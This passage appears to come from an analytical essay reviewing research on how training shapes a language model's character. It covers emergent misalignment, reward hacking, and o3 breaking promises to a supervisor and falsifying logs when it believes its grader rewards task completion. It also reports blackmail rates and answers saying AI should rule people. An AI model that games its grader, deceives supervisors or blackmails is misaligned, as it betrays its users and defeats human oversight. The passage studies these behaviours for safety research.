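If post-training selects a character, teaching a model one bad habit might also change behaviour that seems unrelated. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found such an effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

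In a comparison experiment, the users explained that they needed the same insecure code for a class on computer security, and the broad misalignment didn't appear. This suggests that the model trained without that explanation had learned something about the kind of character who would write the code, since writing insecure code for a security class isn't a sign of bad character. That model still answered most questions normally, so the training had made a bad character more likely without replacing the old one.

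Emergent misalignment can arise even when researchers haven't designed the training data to be harmful. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during realistic training also became more misaligned in other situations. One remedy is to tell the model during training that it may cheat, so that cheating is no longer evidence of a bad character. Including good examples in pretraining doesn't seem to provide the same protection. Tice and colleagues found that this method didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

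These findings support the persona view over the idea that post-training adds a set of separate habits. They also support Yudkowsky and Soares's more general warning that developers can't assume a model has only the aims they meant to train. But the misaligned answers resemble those of villains in human fiction, and the experiments provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would pursue something far from any human goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

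### Does good behaviour carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in the fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

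The researchers got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Claude didn't face the dilemma itself and had no tools to act with. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader automated audit, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the test. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why.

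Another experiment used only prediction training to change a model's behavior. Researchers trained the model to predict documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a small amount of ordinary conversational training. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. These findings agree with those of Tice and colleagues and extend them to much more capable models.

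Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers at OpenAI report more success using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. Their model did better than one that had used the same amount of computation on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks.

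These reports are compatible, because a model can improve on most benchmarks and still behave badly in particular contexts. Fine-tuning on just 3 million tokens of advice changed a model's behaviour widely, which is evidence against the view that a lightly fine-tuned model is still essentially a neutral simulator. The effects of post-training also depended heavily on context, so it seems less likely that post-training reliably produces one stable character.

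### Siding with the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want will behave the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. The bank advisers' letters had the same problem, because the suitable product always paid the higher commission.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model to predict thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate what they had read.

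The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
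|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often after coming to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before training on any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal. The late version seems to have already been acting on the assumption that graders reward finished tasks.

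The late version might just have been better at absorbing documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other in pairs. As training went on, the models followed the grader more often on average across 14 coding tests, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes better absorption an unlikely explanation, although on two of the four main tests the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

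The method isn't perfectly reliable. Højmark and colleagues tried it on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the method. They may be right, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training did shift it towards users.

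*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) also reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning needn't produce a model that sides with its grader.

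This experiment comes closest of all of them to measuring a goal. In several different situations, including one that tempted it to falsify a log, the late version acted on what it believed the grader rewarded, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that doing so was deceptive. That supports people such as Byrnes and Herd, who expect later training to be a source of goals. It doesn't show whether the model treats reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, since both would produce the same behaviour here. It also doesn't count against Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation, because o3 had long since stopped being an imitator.

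### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

Developers don't set out to reward thinking about the grader, so why would it become more common? Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, then after one round the share that involves thinking about the grader is

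0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 11.8%.

After 20 rounds it is 81%. The same thing happens if the trait doesn't cause success but tends to occur in successful attempts.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

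Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where *z* is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without, *w* is the success rate and *w̄* is its average. In the example, the covariance is 0.009 and the average success rate is 0.51, which gives the increase of 1.8 points. The estimates that Soubki and colleagues made with their version of the equation closely matched the changes they observed in language models during reinforcement learning.

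In this calculation, pretraining sets how common a trait is at the start, and reinforcement learning determines how fast it spreads. A trait that starts in 10% of attempts reaches half of them in about 12 rounds, while one that starts in 1 in 10,000 takes about 50. So a trait that is a thousand times rarer takes only about four times as long, provided training samples enough attempts to include the rare ones. This may limit how much good examples in pretraining can counteract traits that later training favours.

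Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a similar framework for measuring which training pressures spread which traits. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. Suppose each kind of task has its own trick, and the odds of using it double with every round of training on that task. The odds of thinking about the grader rise by only a fifth per round, but they rise on every task. After 100 rounds on a single task, the trick's odds have grown far more. If the 100 rounds cover 100 different tasks, each trick's odds double once, while the odds of thinking about the grader grow by a factor of about 80 million. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with another simplified model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate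 even if it was very rare at first.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more varied training improved Claude's behaviour. When they added more elaborate instructions and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, to conversations that tested harmlessness, its behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster. Both findings can be right, because variety favours whatever works across all the tasks. That could be good behaviour itself if graders reliably reward it, but it is more likely to be a strategy of working out what the grader rewards if graders often reward cheating.

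### Could anyone have derived these results from completeness?

The rhyme experiment comes closest to something a completeness argument could have predicted. An ideal predictor has to give the right probabilities to the words in the middle of a line, and those probabilities depend on the possible rhymes, so it must take the rhymes into account. But it could do this in many ways, and the argument doesn't imply that a small commercial model would do it at all, or that it would have candidate words ready at the line break.

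Mahoney's argument applies equally to all four bodies of text in the pretraining experiment. An ideal predictor of any of them would answer questions the way that text suggests an AI would. From this, one could have guessed that good examples would help, but could not have worked out that 1% of the text would reduce misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, that the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover, or that bad examples would matter so much less.

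Completeness arguments are even less able to explain the results on later training, because they contain no premise about rewards. The early and late versions of o3 came from the same training run, so they had the same pretraining. Anything that follows from learning to predict text is therefore true of both, but changing what they believed about the grader moved one by 16 points and the other by 78.
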